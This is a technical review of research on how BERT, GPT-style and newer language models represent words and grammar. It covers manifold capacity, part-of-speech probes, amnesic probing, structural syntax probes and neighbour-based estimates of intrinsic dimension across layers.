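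*exBERT* (2019), which describes a tool for exploring a model's vectors, gives a single example of how this happens. When the mask token replaced "escape" in a sentence, its vector at first resembled those of punctuation marks and determiners, the most common tokens in English. By layer 5 some of its nearest matches were verbs, and by layer 6 the category was clear. At the last layer BERT had found the right category but not the right word, and its candidates included "see", "hear" and "breathe".

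A probe or a capacity measurement can find a category that the model does not use. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by removing the category from BERT's final vectors and checking whether BERT still predicted words as well. They trained a classifier for the category, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until classifiers failed. For 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags, this removed 675 of the 768 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting masked words fell to 6.0%. However, removing the same number of random directions also reduced accuracy greatly, to 24.7%.

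*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with more precise methods. Mean projection removes only one direction per category, the one between the category's average vector and the average of all other vectors. These are essentially the directions that separate the centres of the category manifolds. LEACE removes roughly the same number of directions, but with a proof that no linear classifier can recover the category afterwards.

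| What was removed from the masked vectors | Directions | Words predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 57.0% |
| Fine part of speech, mean projection | 45 | 34.2% |
| Fine part of speech, LEACE | 45 | 37.6% |
| Random directions (mean projection control) | 45 | 56.7% |
| Coarse part of speech, mean projection | 12 | 48.6% |
| Coarse part of speech, LEACE | 12 | 50.4% |

The random control now has almost no effect, so the drop in accuracy comes from removing the directions that separate parts of speech. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct fine tags as an extra input and retrained the output step, accuracy rose to about 67%. This exceeded the accuracy before the removal because the correct tags provide more information than the model had extracted from context.

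The experiment still can't fully separate the effect of a word's grammatical category from the effect of the word itself. The average vector for a category with few members is close to the average for its most common word, so removing the direction for determiners also removes much of what identifies "the". Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from losing information about specific words. But BERT does depend on the directions that separate grammatical categories, which measuring manifold capacity could not have shown.

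This evidence does not show that BERT determines the category before the word. The *exBERT* example suggests that order, but it is based on only one sentence. Mamou and colleagues found that capacity for words and for categories rose together, which is equally compatible with the model narrowing a set of likely words that happen to share a category.

### Training BERT to recognise parts of speech

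If manifold capacity measures something useful, it should increase when a model learns to separate the categories in question. Mamou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT, or training it further, to tag parts of speech in ordinary text. After different numbers of updates, they recorded capacity at visible tokens and the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the tagger finds most instances of each tag and rarely assigns it wrongly.

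| Updates | Part-of-speech capacity | Capacity relative to input | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0903 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.0915 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0998 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.1362 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.2361 | 1.63 | 0.87 |

The correlation between capacity and F1 was 0.93, and Mamou and colleagues conclude that capacity can capture performance on the task. But a high correlation is unsurprising with only five measurements of two quantities that both rise during training. In the first ten updates, F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.34, over a third of its total gain, while capacity made only about 7% of its total gain. The output step that assigns tags is new at the start of fine-tuning. Apparently, it first learned to use the separation that BERT already had, and the layers below then increased that separation.

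F1 was close to zero when capacity was already more than twice the baseline, so a low score can result from an output step that reads the wrong directions. *The Geometry of Prompting* explains failures in larger models the same way.

Dividing each capacity by its relative value gives the capacity of the input embedding, which stayed between about 0.14 and 0.15 throughout fine-tuning, so fine-tuning changed how the layers process words much more than it changed the words' starting vectors. By the end, part-of-speech capacity at visible tokens rose with depth, whereas in the original BERT it fell. Mixing in context therefore does not have to lower this capacity, since the same architecture can raise it when the task rewards doing so.

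At visible tokens, the other labels, including words, also gained capacity, although the model was trained only on parts of speech. At masked positions, fine-tuning had little effect on parts of speech. Most other labels gained slightly, but words and named entities became harder to separate. BERT saw no mask tokens during fine-tuning, so nothing in the new task preserved its ability to tell missing words apart.

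### Where masked and visible vectors lie

The opposite capacity trends leave open whether masked and visible vectors end up in the same part of the space. One might expect them to at the last layer, because BERT must sometimes predict a word that is still visible during training.

In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues compared RoBERTa's last-layer vectors for visible and masked tokens, using text from human dialogues. They estimated the local intrinsic dimension around each token from the distances to its nearest neighbours. For visible tokens, the median was about 7, and the middle half of the estimates fell between about 5.5 and 8. Masked tokens had a similar median and range, though the estimates for visible tokens were more spread out.

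That similarity doesn't conflict with Mamou and colleagues' results. The local dimension is calculated without labels from a small neighbourhood, so it doesn't show whether nouns and verbs are separable. Two clouds of points can also have the same local dimension and lie far apart. Ruppik and colleagues wanted to know whether they could use visible tokens in place of masked ones, which take more computation to collect because each requires its own run of the model. They found that they could when estimating average dimension in the last layer. The comparison doesn't cover the earlier layers, where Mamou and colleagues' results suggest that the two kinds of vector differ most.

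*Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (Meng, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) compared all the layers of RoBERTa on 5 million tokens. It used the effective rank, the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the total squared length of a set of vectors. The effective rank of the masked vectors increased from layer to layer.

This rise in effective rank is compatible with the falling manifold dimension that Mamou and colleagues found at masked positions in this and other models, because effective rank describes all the masked vectors together, while manifold dimension describes one category at a time. Suppose the vectors for 80 missing words begin as one shared cloud that varies in 20 directions. If they later form 80 tight clusters, each cluster may vary in only 5 directions, but the clusters' centres can span up to 79 directions. The rank of the whole set then increases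 while the dimension of each group decreases, as expected when the groups separate.

Meng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the increase. The input vectors at masked positions differ only in their position information, which they argue spans relatively few directions. The last layer has to produce a different list of word probabilities for each context, and a few directions can't generate that much variety, so the number of directions has to grow between the two.

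They then ran the same text without any masks. Describing the vectors took fewer directions than when 15% of the tokens were masked, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. RoBERTa apparently uses some directions mainly for masked positions. Predictive and contextualised manifolds therefore don't completely share a space, even where their local dimensions match.

The representations of masked and visible tokens can still share the directions that distinguish categories. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) reports a direct test in another network that learned by filling in masked tokens. A linear probe trained only on visible tokens to identify the object each token belonged to classified masked tokens more accurately in deeper layers. If BERT behaves similarly, a plane that separates visible nouns from visible verbs should also separate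 masked nouns from masked verbs better in deeper layers. Mamou and colleagues analysed the two sets separately, so their experiment can't confirm this.

### The missing half of the GPT experiment

Mamou and colleagues list GPT among the models in both the masked and visible halves of their comparison. But GPT has no mask token, and their description of the method mentions masking only for BERT-based models. The masked results therefore probably cover four models, and the GPT results probably cover only visible tokens labelled by the current word.

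That leaves out next-word manifolds, which are GPT vectors grouped by the word that comes next and the closest equivalent of BERT's predictive manifolds. The fall in capacity at GPT's visible tokens fits the earlier expectation that grouping by the current word is replaced by grouping by the next one. Without measuring those manifolds, the fall doesn't show that GPT separates words less well than BERT.

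He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, made the missing next-token measurement in the same GPT and in later models, including GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. At each layer, they fitted a linear regression from the vectors to the next token and calculated the share of variance it left unexplained. This share fell by a nearly constant factor per layer. The unexplained share for the current token rose with depth, so the next token became easier to predict from the vectors as they lost information about the current one. BERT and RoBERTa showed no such regular improvement for the next token, but they showed a noisier version of the pattern when He and Su tested masked tokens instead.

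The trend depended on training, as in Mamou and colleagues' control. It was absent from a Pythia model with random weights but had appeared by about 8,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps.

The regression is a crude measure of separability, however. He and Su represented each token by its number in the vocabulary list, as if token 500 were halfway between tokens 400 and 600. In many vocabularies, common tokens tend to have lower numbers, so the regression may partly predict how common the next word is instead of which word it is. The improvement is also small: in the first GPT, each layer multiplied the unexplained share by about 0.993, a total drop of only 7% between layers 1 and 12. With such a small drop, a decline by a constant factor is almost impossible to distinguish from a straight line.

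The tuned lenses of Lombardo and colleagues are better evidence because they predict actual words. Their accuracy also rises with depth, though they predict the model's own final choice rather than the word in the text. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) compares hundreds of autoregressive models for neural collapse, a state in which the vectors of each class shrink towards a single point and the classes' centres spread out evenly. With the next token as the class, larger and longer-trained models came closer to this state. Models closer to it also tended to predict new text better, even among models of the same scale. All this makes it likely that capacity for next-word manifolds would rise with depth in GPT, but none of this evidence measures that capacity.

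### Manifold capacity in newer models

Chung, who helped develop the capacity theory and worked on the 2020 test, has since applied the measure to larger autoregressive models, but with different labels. For *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues grouped sentences by sentiment, such as joy or fear. They ended each prompt with "Category:" so that the model had to name the sentiment next. The vector at the colon plays much the same role as the vector at a masked position in BERT. It starts with no information about the sentence, and the model's layers must add enough to predict the answer.

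An instruction that listed the possible categories raised capacity at this position, compared with a prompt that contained only the sentence. The difference appeared as early as layer 8 and lasted to the final layers. Worked examples raised capacity further. As in BERT's predictive manifolds, the groups spread in fewer directions when they became more separable. Because the comparison is mainly between prompts at the same layer, it supports the link between prediction and separability more than a steady rise with depth.

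In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tracked capacity over time instead of across layers. They had Ministral 3 8B, a model trained to reason in writing, evaluate 256 nested true-or-false expressions step by step. They grouped the vectors at layer 20 by whether a given step's answer was true or false. Capacity for that step rose sharply just before the model wrote the answer, then fell. It rose again, less strongly, when a later step needed the answer. Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b, showed the same pattern.

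Neither experiment repeats the 2020 test, so the findings for words and parts of speech still rest on five models from 2018 and 2019. Chun and colleagues call the use of capacity theory on large language models "nascent". But the reasoning experiment suggests another way to interpret the fall at BERT's visible tokens. In Ministral, a linear probe could still read a step's answer long after its capacity had dropped, so low capacity did not mean the model had lost the information.

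## Why classifiers improve with depth while capacity falls

Part-of-speech probes are also more accurate at BERT's last layer than at its input, even though capacity is lower. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe on visible tokens at each layer of the smaller BERT. Accuracy was 90.0% at the input, 93.8% at layer 1, 97.0% at layer 6 and 96.1% at layer 12. From the input to the last layer, the error rate fell by more than half, while the capacity of BERT's part-of-speech manifolds fell by about 40%.

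Probes become more accurate with depth because deeper vectors contain context, which helps the probe tell different uses of a word apart. At the input, the vector for "cut" is the same for the noun and the verb, apart from position, so a probe can do little better than give each word its most common tag. Context does not explain why the tags also become harder to separate with depth.

### Words with several tags

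Mamou and colleagues looked for the answer in 25 words whose tag depends on context. Each takes at least three tags in the Penn Treebank. "Back", for example, can be a noun, adjective, adverb or particle, and "cut" can be a noun or any of three verb forms.

One plot shows the vectors along their main directions of variation, coloured by tag. In the first layer, each word formed its own cluster, with its different tags mixed together. In later layers, the clusters grew larger and vectors with different tags moved apart within each cluster.

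Mamou and colleagues then grouped the vectors of all 25 words by tag. Capacity rose with depth, while radius, dimension and centre correlation fell. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. They suggest that it weakens in later layers because BERT has to predict the word itself at the end, which could bring the vectors for different uses of "cut" closer together again. For randomly sampled words, part-of-speech capacity fell with depth, as before.

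Mamou and colleagues conclude that context raises accuracy by separating the uses of each word, but lowers capacity by spreading out every word's vectors.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The 25 words cover only 13 of the 33 tags, and "half" is the only word that can be a determiner. The tags of ambiguous words also almost coincide at the input, so their capacity probably starts near the baseline and can't fall much. But a low starting point doesn't guarantee that capacity will rise, so the result is good evidence that BERT separates the uses of a word.

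### A worked example with two words

Suppose "cut" occurs 18 times as a verb and twice as a noun, while "call" occurs 18 times as a noun and twice as a verb. Each vector has three coordinates, one for the word, one for the tag and one for everything else in the context.

At the input, the word coordinate is −5 for "cut" and 5 for "call", and the tag and context coordinates are 0. In a deeper layer, the word coordinate is the same, but the tag coordinate is −1 for verbs and 1 for nouns. The context coordinate is 6 for half of the occurrences of each kind and −6 for the other half.

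| Measure | Input | Deeper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the noun and verb uses of a word, along the tag coordinate | 0 | 2 |
| Spread of each class, relative to the distance between class centres | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Correct tags, using all three coordinates | 36 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Correct tags, using only the sum of the coordinates | 36 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

A probe that has all three coordinates can rely on the tag coordinate alone, so its accuracy rises to 100%. The search for manifold capacity uses random projections, so a classifier can't choose the most convenient coordinates. Adding up the three coordinates imitates such a projection. The sum is −12 or 0 for the verb "cut" and 12 or 0 for the noun "call", so half of the typical verbs coincide with half of the typical nouns.

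Real probes also need very few directions if those directions are chosen for the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, limited a linear probe on ELMo to ten directions, and it still gave 97.0% of words the correct tag out of 45. In BERT's deeper layers, separating half of all random splits of 33 tags takes about 365 randomly chosen dimensions. Much of this gap probably comes from the difference between chosen and random directions. However, the models also differ, and a split counts towards capacity only if every vector is on the correct side, whereas a probe can make some mistakes.

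### Closed classes lose their head start

The fall in capacity comes mainly from closed word classes, such as determiners and prepositions. A closed class contains few words, so a sample of 50 occurrences repeats the same ones many times. These classes behave much like single words, which start well separated and spread out with depth. Mamou and colleagues found that the radius and dimension of closed classes rose and their capacity fell substantially. Open classes, such as nouns and verbs, started tangled and changed little. Parts of speech and semantic tags with more distinct words kept more of their capacity between the first and last layers.

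The division between open and closed classes is rough, because the researchers' lists put foreign words in both groups and count numerals as a closed class. But we can use the rule for averaging capacities to estimate how far the closed classes fell. Overall part-of-speech capacity fell from 0.148 to 0.090, so the average inverse capacity rose from 6.8 to 11.1. If the open classes made up half of the tags and didn't change at all, the average inverse for the closed classes must have risen by 8.6. Since no class can have a capacity above 2, the closed classes would have ended with a capacity of at most about 0.11, losing nearly all of their initial lead over the open classes.

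This loss hardly affects a probe's accuracy. Capacity gives each tag equal weight, so the tag for "whose" counts as much as the tag for singular nouns, whereas accuracy weights tags by how often they occur. A probe can also still recognise "the" as a determiner after the vectors for "the" have spread out. Most of the probe's improvement must come from words it tagged wrongly at the input, such as the less common uses of ambiguous words.

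### How many examples the classifier gets

Whether a classifier improves with depth also depends on how much training data it has. Mamou and colleagues trained part-of-speech classifiers on either 80% or 10% of the vectors. At masked positions, the classifiers improved with depth in both cases. At visible tokens, the share of each class that they recognised rose with depth when they trained on 80% of the vectors, in line with Liu and colleagues' results, but fell, as capacity does, when they trained on 10%.

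If the classifiers were trained on the same samples used to measure capacity, the smaller training set had about five examples of each tag, or roughly 165 vectors in 768 dimensions. With so few vectors, a hyperplane can fit almost any labelling, and the examples barely determine which directions distinguish the tags.

In the two-word example, suppose a classifier is trained on just one verb, a "cut" with a context coordinate of −6, and one noun, a "call" with a context coordinate of 6. It separates them with the widest-margin plane. At the input, this plane tags 36 of the 40 occurrences correctly. In the deeper layer it tags only 20 correctly, no better than chance, because the two examples differ most in their context coordinate. More training examples would reveal that context varies independently of the tag.

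About half of the tags in Mamou and colleagues' test were closed classes, and five examples can include most of the common words in a small class. Word identity is therefore unusually helpful in their small training set, and it is easiest to read at the input. Hewitt and Liang's results seem to conflict with this. They found that with less training data, probes on ELMo became unable to memorise words sooner than they became unable to identify parts of speech. But their probes had to memorise the vocabulary of a whole corpus.

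### Reading the word instead of the tag

Hewitt and Liang's control measures how well a probe can recognise the word itself. It gives each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can learn the tags only by identifying the words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on real tags says much less about the vectors. The linear probe's results also changed between layers:

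| ELMo vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Words are harder to recognise from layer 2 than from layer 1, so a probe on layer 2 probably relies more on grammatical information that the network took from context. Accuracy alone does not show this, because the probe is less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1 and barely more accurate than on an untrained network. The same reasoning applies to BERT, where probe accuracy drops by less than a point after layer 6 even though words become much harder to separate with depth.

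Selectivity can't show which layer represents grammar best, though, because it rises whenever words become harder to recognise, even if the layer contains no more grammatical information.

### Does BERT process language in stages?

Older language software tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and only later worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order, using eight labelling tasks and two measures.

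For the first measure, they trained a classifier on a weighted mixture of all the layers. If s(ℓ) is the weight of layer ℓ and the weights sum to one, then

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

A high value means that the classifier relies mostly on late layers.

For the second measure, they trained a series of classifiers. The first had only the input layer, and each later one had one more layer than the one before. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement from adding layer ℓ, then

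expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with ℓ starting at 1

For example, if scores rise from 80 to 90, 94 and 95 as the first three layers are added, the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 15, or 1.4. Because every classifier has the input layer, the word itself is always available, so its fading in deeper layers can't distort the result.

On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was much the same in the 24-layer and 12-layer versions of BERT. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over most of the network.

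In the 24-layer model, however, the improvements were often largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixture weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that the classifiers label many easy cases using shallow cues in the early layers. Individual sentences also departed from the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers first labelled "Toronto" as a place, and changed this to an organisation (the sports team) only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

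The expected layer also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases in each dataset. Suppose BERT resolves the easy cases of every task at layer 2 and the hard ones at layer 12. A task with 80% easy cases has an expected layer of 4, and a task with 40% has an expected layer of 8, although BERT handles both the same way. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this work in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that the evidence for a pipeline was inconclusive.

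Liu and colleagues' probes provide a partial check, because they read one layer at a time. These are their scores at the input, the best layer (with its number) and the last layer:

| Label | BERT, 12 layers | First GPT, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.0, 97.0 (6), 96.1 | 89.5, 93.8 (4 and 5), 92.2 |
| Semantic tag | 82.3, 93.7 (6), 92.3 | 81.2, 87.8 (5), 87.4 |
| CCG supertag | 71.5, 93.7 (8), 92.2 | 71.6, 82.7 (12), 82.7 |
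| Phrase three levels above the word | 46.1, 66.7 (8), 62.9 | 46.3, 64.0 (8), 58.7 |
| Named entity | 53.5, 82.7 (9), 80.6 | 46.3, 58.1 (12), 58.1 |
| Coreference | 74.9, 76.9 (11), 76.8 | 72.6, 76.1 (5), 70.4 |

In BERT, the best layers for each task roughly follow Tenney and colleagues' order, but accuracy changes little around each peak. Part-of-speech accuracy varies by less than 0.3 points between layers 5 and 9, so the exact position of its peak isn't very informative. Accuracy on semantic tags peaks as early as accuracy on parts of speech, perhaps because both depend heavily on the word itself.

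GPT doesn't follow the order. Coreference, which should come last, peaks at layer 5 and then falls below its input score. Coreference scores are weak evidence in either model, because static GloVe vectors score 73.0 and no layer of either model in the table beats that by more than four points.

Even a consistent order wouldn't show that BERT works like the older software. Liu and colleagues suggest that some semantic information appears in the upper layers because it happens to help with those layers' task of predicting words.

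### Syntax trees as distances

The labels so far describe single words or pairs of words. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a sentence's whole grammatical tree. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "store" and "was" are close in the text but four links apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are directly linked.

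Their structural probe learns a matrix B that transforms the vectors so that the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them:

d(u, v) = ‖B(hᵤ − hᵥ)‖²

Training adjusts B to minimise the average absolute difference between d(u, v) and the true number of links between u and v. To recover a tree for a new sentence, the probe connects all the words without loops, keeping the total distance as small as possible.

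Squaring the distances makes it possible to fit a tree into ordinary space. Suppose a word has three dependents. Each is one link from the word and two links from each of the others. With unsquared distances, two dependents that are 2 apart must be on exactly opposite sides of the word, which leaves no place for the third. With squared distances, each link can have length 1 and its own direction, at right angles to the rest. By Pythagoras's theorem, two words four links apart then have a squared distance of 4.

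Hewitt and Manning found such transformations for ELMo and BERT, but not for baseline vectors that hadn't learned to use context, so the probe didn't construct the trees by itself. The recovered trees were imperfect. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post that explains the method, gives examples of the probe attaching "the" to a verb, which a normal parser would never do. But subjects stayed close to their verbs in the trees even when several other nouns came between them in the sentence.

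Hewitt and Manning also found a transformation in which a vector's squared length matches the word's depth in the tree. Capacity does not depend on the order of the depths, which may be why it barely changed at BERT's visible tokens. Mamou and colleagues found that the centres of the depth groups were most strongly correlated in the intermediate layers, which may reflect this ordering.

A structural probe may succeed without detecting syntax in the linguist's sense. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that such probes rely on heuristic or statistical cues. For example, many grammatically linked words are next to each other, so a probe could recover many links from word positions alone.

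### Does the order hold in newer GPT-style models?

Researchers have since repeated much of this work on larger models, and they usually find syntactic information. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, found that 85% of 147 probing studies of Transformers reported recovering syntax. Some researchers have also used the structural probe. For example, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains a separate one, limited to 64 directions, at every layer.

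Researchers agree less about the order. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes syntax followed by semantics as the emerging consensus, but its geometric tests only partly confirm that order.

Word meaning does not fit that consensus neatly. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on Llama-2, an autoregressive model with 32 layers. The experiment used cosine similarities, corrected for anisotropy, to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8, about a quarter of the way through the network. In BERT-style models, later layers are typically more informative about word meaning.

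Grammatical information is also available that early in some GPT-style models. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, German inflection was as readable a quarter of the way through the layers as in any later layer tested. If these models are typical, a word's grammatical form and its meaning become readable at similar depths.

The two kinds of model probably differ because they predict different things. A GPT-style model has to shift from representing the current word to predicting the next one, so it benefits from working out the current word's meaning early. BERT keeps representing the word at the same position until the last layer. The claim that syntax comes before semantics is therefore better supported for BERT than for GPT-style models, and even in BERT it describes an average tendency, not a fixed sequence of steps.

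### Readable, separable and used

Three properties can make a layer seem to "contain" parts of speech. Parts of speech are readable if a trained classifier can identify them in new examples. They are separable if their manifold capacity is high. The model uses them if changing the part-of-speech information in its vectors changes its predictions in the expected way.

Classifiers can identify the parts of speech of BERT's visible tokens at every layer, and are most accurate in the middle layers. With depth, the parts of speech become less separable overall but more separable among ambiguous words. At masked positions, classifiers become more accurate with depth, and the parts of speech become more separable.

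The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is narrower. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed the part-of-speech directions only from BERT's final vectors at masked positions, so their experiment can't show where in the network BERT uses this information.

The orderings and the syntax trees are evidence only that the information is readable, as Tenney and colleagues acknowledge. The model may use the information at a different layer from the one where a probe works best. To find where the model uses it, researchers would have to alter the information at different depths and measure how the predictions change.

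## The rise and fall of estimated dimension in GPT-style models

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of vectors locally. Unlike probes and manifold capacity, it can be estimated without labels, so it isn't limited to categories that researchers have chosen in advance. In GPT-style models, the estimates rise in the early layers and later fall. Some researchers link the rise to the model's first full analysis of the text, while others argue that the estimates don't measure dimension at all.

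### Estimating dimension from neighbour distances

In d dimensions, the number of points within a small radius r of a point grows roughly as rᵈ. Counting points at different radii therefore gives an estimate of d, but this takes huge samples when d is large. In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) showed how to estimate d using only each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂.

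Suppose the points lie evenly around a given point, at least as far out as its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that r₂ is more than m times r₁ is the chance that the nearest neighbour falls inside a ball with a radius m times smaller, which is the ratio of the two volumes:

P(r₂/r₁ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the first in 91% of cases. In 20 dimensions this happens in only 15% of cases, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. The formula implies that the natural logarithm of the ratio averages 1/d, so

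d ≈ 1 / (average of log(r₂/r₁))

When the mean log ratio is 0.05, the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, and the estimated dimension is 20. Density doesn't affect the estimate, because packing the points more closely shrinks both distances by the same factor. Adding the same large offset to every vector doesn't affect it either, although this can push their average cosine similarity close to 1.

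Facco and colleagues discard the largest 10% of the ratios to limit the influence of outliers, then fit a straight line to the rest. With 2,500 points, they estimated a dimension of 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet.

### Choosing a scale

Estimates of dimension depend on scale, just as a sheet of paper looks two-dimensional to a reader but has thickness under a microscope. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. When they kept only about 1,000 of the points, neighbours were so far apart that the noise didn't matter, and the estimate was 2. As they kept more, neighbours got closer together and the estimate rose. They recommend looking for a range of scales over which the estimate stays the same.

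Discarding points makes an estimate less precise. GRIDE, the method that Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, introduced, keeps all the points and compares more distant neighbours instead, such as the 32nd and the 64th. A ball that contains twice as many neighbours has about twice the volume, so

d ≈ log 2 / log(r₆₄/r₃₂)

If the 64th neighbour is 3.5% farther away than the 32nd, the dimension is about 20. GRIDE replaces this approximation with the exact probability distribution of the ratio between the two distances and finds the dimension d that makes the observed ratios most likely.

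Denti and colleagues tested GRIDE on 5,000 points along a noisy spiral in three dimensions. A single variable determines the position along the spiral, so they give its true dimension as 1. The two-neighbour formula gave 2.99, because at short range it mostly measures the noise. GRIDE gave 2.70 with the 100th and 200th neighbours, 1.56 with the 250th and 500th, and 0.997 with the 750th and 1,500th. These estimates never level off, so a researcher who didn't know the true dimension could not have chosen the right neighbours from them.

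### Five models with a peak

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applied GRIDE to five autoregressive models with between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters: OPT, Pythia, OLMo, Mistral and Llama 3. Each has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The text came from Wikipedia articles, novels, and the Pile, a large mixed collection of text used to train language models. From each corpus, the team drew five sets of 10,000 sequences, each 20 tokens long.

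They recorded only the last token's vector, because in an autoregressive model only that vector can depend on the whole sequence. Each point therefore represents a stretch of text rather than a word. For each model and corpus, they found the scale at which the dimension estimate levelled off, usually around the 32nd neighbour, and used it for every layer. Halving or doubling this scale hardly changed the results.

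The estimates were on the order of 10 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. They rose to a peak that began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, between about layers 17 and 23. All five models had a second peak near the output, which was lower than the first except in OLMo. Smaller and larger versions of Pythia had the same profile, and sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in Pythia and OPT.

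*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) reports a similar rise and fall in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, using three estimators. The pattern was clearest in the output of the feed-forward step, before the model adds it to the token's vector. The changes were more gradual in the vector itself, which Cheng and colleagues measured. In most models, estimated dimension peaked at about the layer where confident answers first appeared. However, Joshi and colleagues read those answers by projecting intermediate vectors onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and the logit lens can miss predictions that a layer already contains.

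Two controls by Cheng and colleagues also suggest that the peak has something to do with language. In one, they shuffled the words of each corpus, and the estimates stayed low at every layer. Shuffling keeps the same words in the same proportions, so lexical diversity can't explain the difference. They sometimes used different scales for ordinary and shuffled text, such as the 32nd neighbour for ordinary novels and the 128th for shuffled ones in Llama 3. But for novels in OPT and Pythia, they used the same scale for both kinds of text, and ordinary text still had the higher peak.

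For the other control, they measured Pythia at several points in its training. The estimates grew at every layer as training went on, and the profile became more peaked. The peak is therefore learned, and it depends on word order.

Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, the layer where the peak began had a rank correlation of 0.65 with surprisal, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that follow. Peak height had a weaker correlation with surprisal of −0.46, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Both correlations come from only five models, each counted once per corpus, and OPT's peak was so much later than the others that it could account for much of the first correlation.

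### Which neighbours stay neighbours

The dimension of a cloud doesn't show which texts lie close together in it. To compare layers in this respect, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance, which measures how well nearest neighbours at one layer predict nearest neighbours at another. For each of N points, find its nearest neighbour at layer A, then find that neighbour's rank among all the neighbours at layer B:

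Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank at layer B)

With 10,000 points, Δ is 0.0002 if every point has the same nearest neighbour at both layers. If the layers are unrelated, the average rank is about 5,000 and Δ is about 1. Because the measure uses ranks, it can compare layers whose distances differ greatly in size. *Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance*, which applies the measure to medical data on Covid-19 patients, reports that the choice of distance formula makes little difference.

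Information imbalance can differ by direction, for example when one layer contains all the information in another and more. Suppose layer A records a text's topic and tense, while layer B records only the topic. Neighbours at A share a topic, so they are also close at B, and Δ(A → B) is low. Neighbours at B can have any tense, so they may be far apart at A, and Δ(B → A) is higher.

In the models Cheng and colleagues tested, the imbalance from each layer to the input reached a local maximum around the dimension peak, though less clearly in OLMo. They conclude that these layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation and capture something more abstract. But at the input, the last token's vector contains no information about the rest of the sequence, so its nearest neighbours are texts that end in similar words. A high imbalance therefore means that context matters more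 than the last word in determining which texts are neighbours, which is necessary for an abstract analysis of the text but only weak evidence of one.

Layers at the peak in one model predicted neighbours at the peak in another, with Δ below 0.1, even though different developers built the models. The peak layers in Pythia and OPT predicted neighbours in other models better than those models' layers predicted theirs. Some pairs of layers outside the peaks also matched, so agreement between models doesn't require a high dimension.

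### What classifiers find at the peak

Cheng and colleagues then trained probes with one hidden layer to test what the vectors contain. Two tasks concerned surface features of a sentence, namely its length and which of 1,000 words it contained. The other three each required the probe to detect one kind of altered sentence: those with two neighbouring words swapped ("They were in present droves"), those with a random noun or verb in place of the right one ("a sense of chalk and tranquility"), and those with two clauses in the wrong order.

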